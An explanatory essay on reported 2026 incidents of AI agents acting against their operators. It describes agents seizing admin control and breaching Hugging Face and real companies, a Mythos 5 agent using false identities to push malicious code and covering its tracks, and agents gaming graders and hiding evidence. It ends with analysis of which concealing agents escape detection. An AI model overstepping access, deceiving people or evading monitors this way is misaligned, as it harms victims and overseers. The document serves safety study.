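OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were exchanging messages, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. Staff shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed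 two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board. People had noticed the agents three times in six weeks without recognising where their behaviour was leading. The 27 June alert was highly visible, and staff even traced it to the right test. "Visibly" is therefore the weakest word in the optimists' conclusion, because people can notice misbehaviour without understanding what it means.

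### Break-ins that nobody was looking for

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside partner and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was trying to win a capture-the-flag hacking contest whose targets should have been fictional.

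All three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that they reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. These agents mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry is that an AI will recognise a test. An agent that believes its victims are fictional has no reason to hide from them, so the false belief may explain why it would act so freely.

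The earliest of the three incidents dates from April and went undiscovered for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June 2026, and that came to light only in August.

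The incidents were rare and hard to see. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a thousand of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding an affected run. Anthropic found them because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for and searched every run in which a model could have reached the internet.

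These cases weaken the optimists' case. The agents were wrong even about whether their targets existed, yet the break-ins worked and most of the victims didn't notice. Some plans against people apparently need much less situational knowledge than a conspiracy does. A break-in depends mainly on facts about a computer, which are the same whether the company that owns it is real or fictional.

### The maintainer who said no

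The UK AI Security Institute's tests, which Scientific American reported in August 2026, produced the clearest attempt to deceive a person. The institute asked agents to complete a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, but it also misconfigured some of the instructions. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, which occurred in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

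In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity. Other agents sent malicious files to real people or left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

Nothing in this account suggests that the agent took the maintainer for a fictional character. It anticipated how a person would react and changed its story when that person became suspicious. This meets more of the definition of a misaligned planner than anything the shop agents did. The institute had seen no clearer example of an AI agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

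The plan still failed, because the maintainer rejected the code. The institute had no monitoring designed for this test and discovered the behaviour when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

titotal expects early AIs to do worse at the steps of a plan that depend on people than at the steps they can practise at machine speed. The incidents of 2026 fit this so far. Agents got into the systems of several organisations, while the agent that tried to win a stranger's trust did not get what it wanted. But this is one agent and one maintainer, and someone who had accepted the code might not have known that there was anything to report.

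### An agent in the service of spies

In an earlier case, the agent's operators were the attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts involved over the following ten days.

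The agent was doing what its users asked, apparently believing this was legitimate security work, so the case provides little evidence about how an AI would pursue its own aim. It provides more evidence about blunders. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

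A login that doesn't work resembles the payment account that the shop agent invented, and the campaign's agent made this mistake even though its users badly wanted the campaign to succeed. This supports the optimists, at least for the models of 2025. However, logins are easy to test, and when one of OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face logins in July 2026, it confirmed that they worked before passing them on to the other agents. The two cases involved different models and very different instructions, so they can't show a trend by themselves. But critics expect an agent that wants its plan to work to check a login before relying on it, as OpenAI's agent did.

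### METR's catalogue

Most known incidents are far smaller than these. METR has catalogued 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gives that count.

METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the catalogue complements the blackmail experiments and the lies that vending agents told in simulations.

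Each incident has one score for overreach and another for deception. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and at the highest, it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. METR (2026) defines deception broadly to include lying to users, erasing evidence, and choosing a method because it is less likely to attract attention.

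Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. Routine monitoring could have caught them all, even the five that might have fooled a closer review, if somebody had applied it. Such monitoring was repeatedly missing in 2026. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's break-ins had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

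Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one of the subtler deceptions, in which an agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to a problem widened the margin of error on its own answer so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". Researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it was trying to avoid suspicion. The stakes were trivial, but the agent needed a fairly good idea of what a reviewer would find odd, whereas inventing a payment account shows no such care.

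METR did not conclude that these agents have coherent long-term goals. In all the incidents described here, the agents were pursuing the task at hand, whether for a test or for a human attacker. OpenAI's agents came closest to pursuing something broader, because they sacrificed their own chances to help other agents and handed their notes to successors as their time ran out. But they were helping the others pass the same test. They had no apparent use for Hugging Face beyond that, and no reason to wait before acting.

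### Three explanations

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes that developers built these agents to find weaknesses in software and placed them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks that talk of AIs "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and she worries more about people who would deliberately equip agents to do harm.

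The Hugging Face attack gives her a good deal of support. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents could become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when given the instructions and software that its customers use. If agents with the same motives behave so differently in another setting, the setting matters.

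Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI, sees agents repeatedly taking routes their operators had not authorised. He thinks the behaviour is hard to eliminate, since it appears in models from several developers that have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it. The British tests support his view, because some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

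OpenAI's review of its own training suggests how such a habit develops. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for it, so it took control of the underlying machine. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. On this evidence, Mitchell and Hobbhahn are both partly right. Impossible tasks explain when the agents broke the rules, but the agents had also learned a habit of breaking them in training and carried it from one task to another.

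Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had earlier described AI misbehavior in more mundane terms. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheat without making that clear. He suspects that they seek apparent success, partly because training rewarded work that merely looked good. He does not think this amounts to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, and he finds that models will usually admit to unfinished work when asked.

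Much of this fits OpenAI's agents, which put enormous effort into looking successful to a grader and wrote down how they planned to do it. It fits the agent that invented false identities less well, because deceiving a suspicious stranger takes more deliberate planning than overselling a piece of work. If Greenblatt is right about most cases, part of the critics' objection still stands. These agents tried hard to pass, but few were trying their hardest to hide from people, so their clumsy concealment doesn't show how well a model could hide.

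He also gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will shrink greatly within a year, and a 45% chance that it will practically disappear, though he expects it to persist on work that is very hard to check. But he warns that companies tend to keep whichever training methods produce models that behave well in use. This favours models that stop cheating, but also models, such as schemers, that cheat in training and behave well where people can see them. A fall in incidents could therefore come from either kind of model.

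### Which agents get caught

These records include only cases that someone discovered. Suppose 100 agents act against their instructions, 50 carelessly and 50 carefully, and people catch 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. People will then know of 45 careless cases and five careful ones, so 90% of the known cases will be careless, although the true share is half. Of the 50 agents they miss, 45 will be careful.

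The size of this distortion depends on how far apart the two catch rates are:

odds of carelessness among known cases = true odds × (catch rate for careless agents ÷ catch rate for careful agents)

If careless and careful agents are equally common, and people catch 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones, careless agents will outnumber careful ones nine to one among the known cases. The distortion is smaller if nobody is looking very hard, because more careless agents then escape too. If people caught only 30% of careless agents and 10% of careful ones, 75% of the known cases would look careless. Two of the three victims of the Claude models didn't notice the break-ins, even though the models apparently thought the victims were fictional and so had little reason to hide.

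METR's catalogue has 39 incidents of the simpler kind and five that could fool a closer review, but the actual totals depend on how many of each kind people catch. If they catch 90% of the simpler kind, there were about 43 of those. If they catch 10% of the subtle kind, there were 50 of those, and subtle cases are the majority. If they catch half of the subtle kind, there were only ten. Nobody has measured the catch rates, so the catalogue is compatible with both estimates.

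METR's selection of cases is also skewed in other ways. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it considered cheating and included only those it thought most interesting, so the listed cases are probably more sophisticated than the cheating it found overall. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about three of its models, which may reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

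Searching the same records twice would still lead to an underestimate, because both searches tend to miss the same careful agents. A standard way to estimate the total number of cases, including those missed, is to run two independent searches, multiply the numbers they find and divide by the number found by both. With the catch rates above, each search would find 50 of the 100 agents, and about 41 would turn up in both, giving an estimate of only 61 agents (50 × 50 ÷ 41).

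Companies could measure the catch rates more directly by instructing agents to misbehave as discreetly as possible inside a closed system, without telling the human monitors, and counting how many agents they catch. This would replace an assumed 10% with a measured figure, although an agent that conceals something on request may be worse at it than one with its own reasons for hiding it.

A planner that is still waiting to act is harder to catch because it has not yet done anything people could detect. They would probably have to find it by reading its reasoning, where OpenAI's agents stated their plans plainly. Future models may not do the same, because they will learn from text that includes detailed accounts of how investigators read those agents' reasoning, and some may conclude that a grader reads theirs too.
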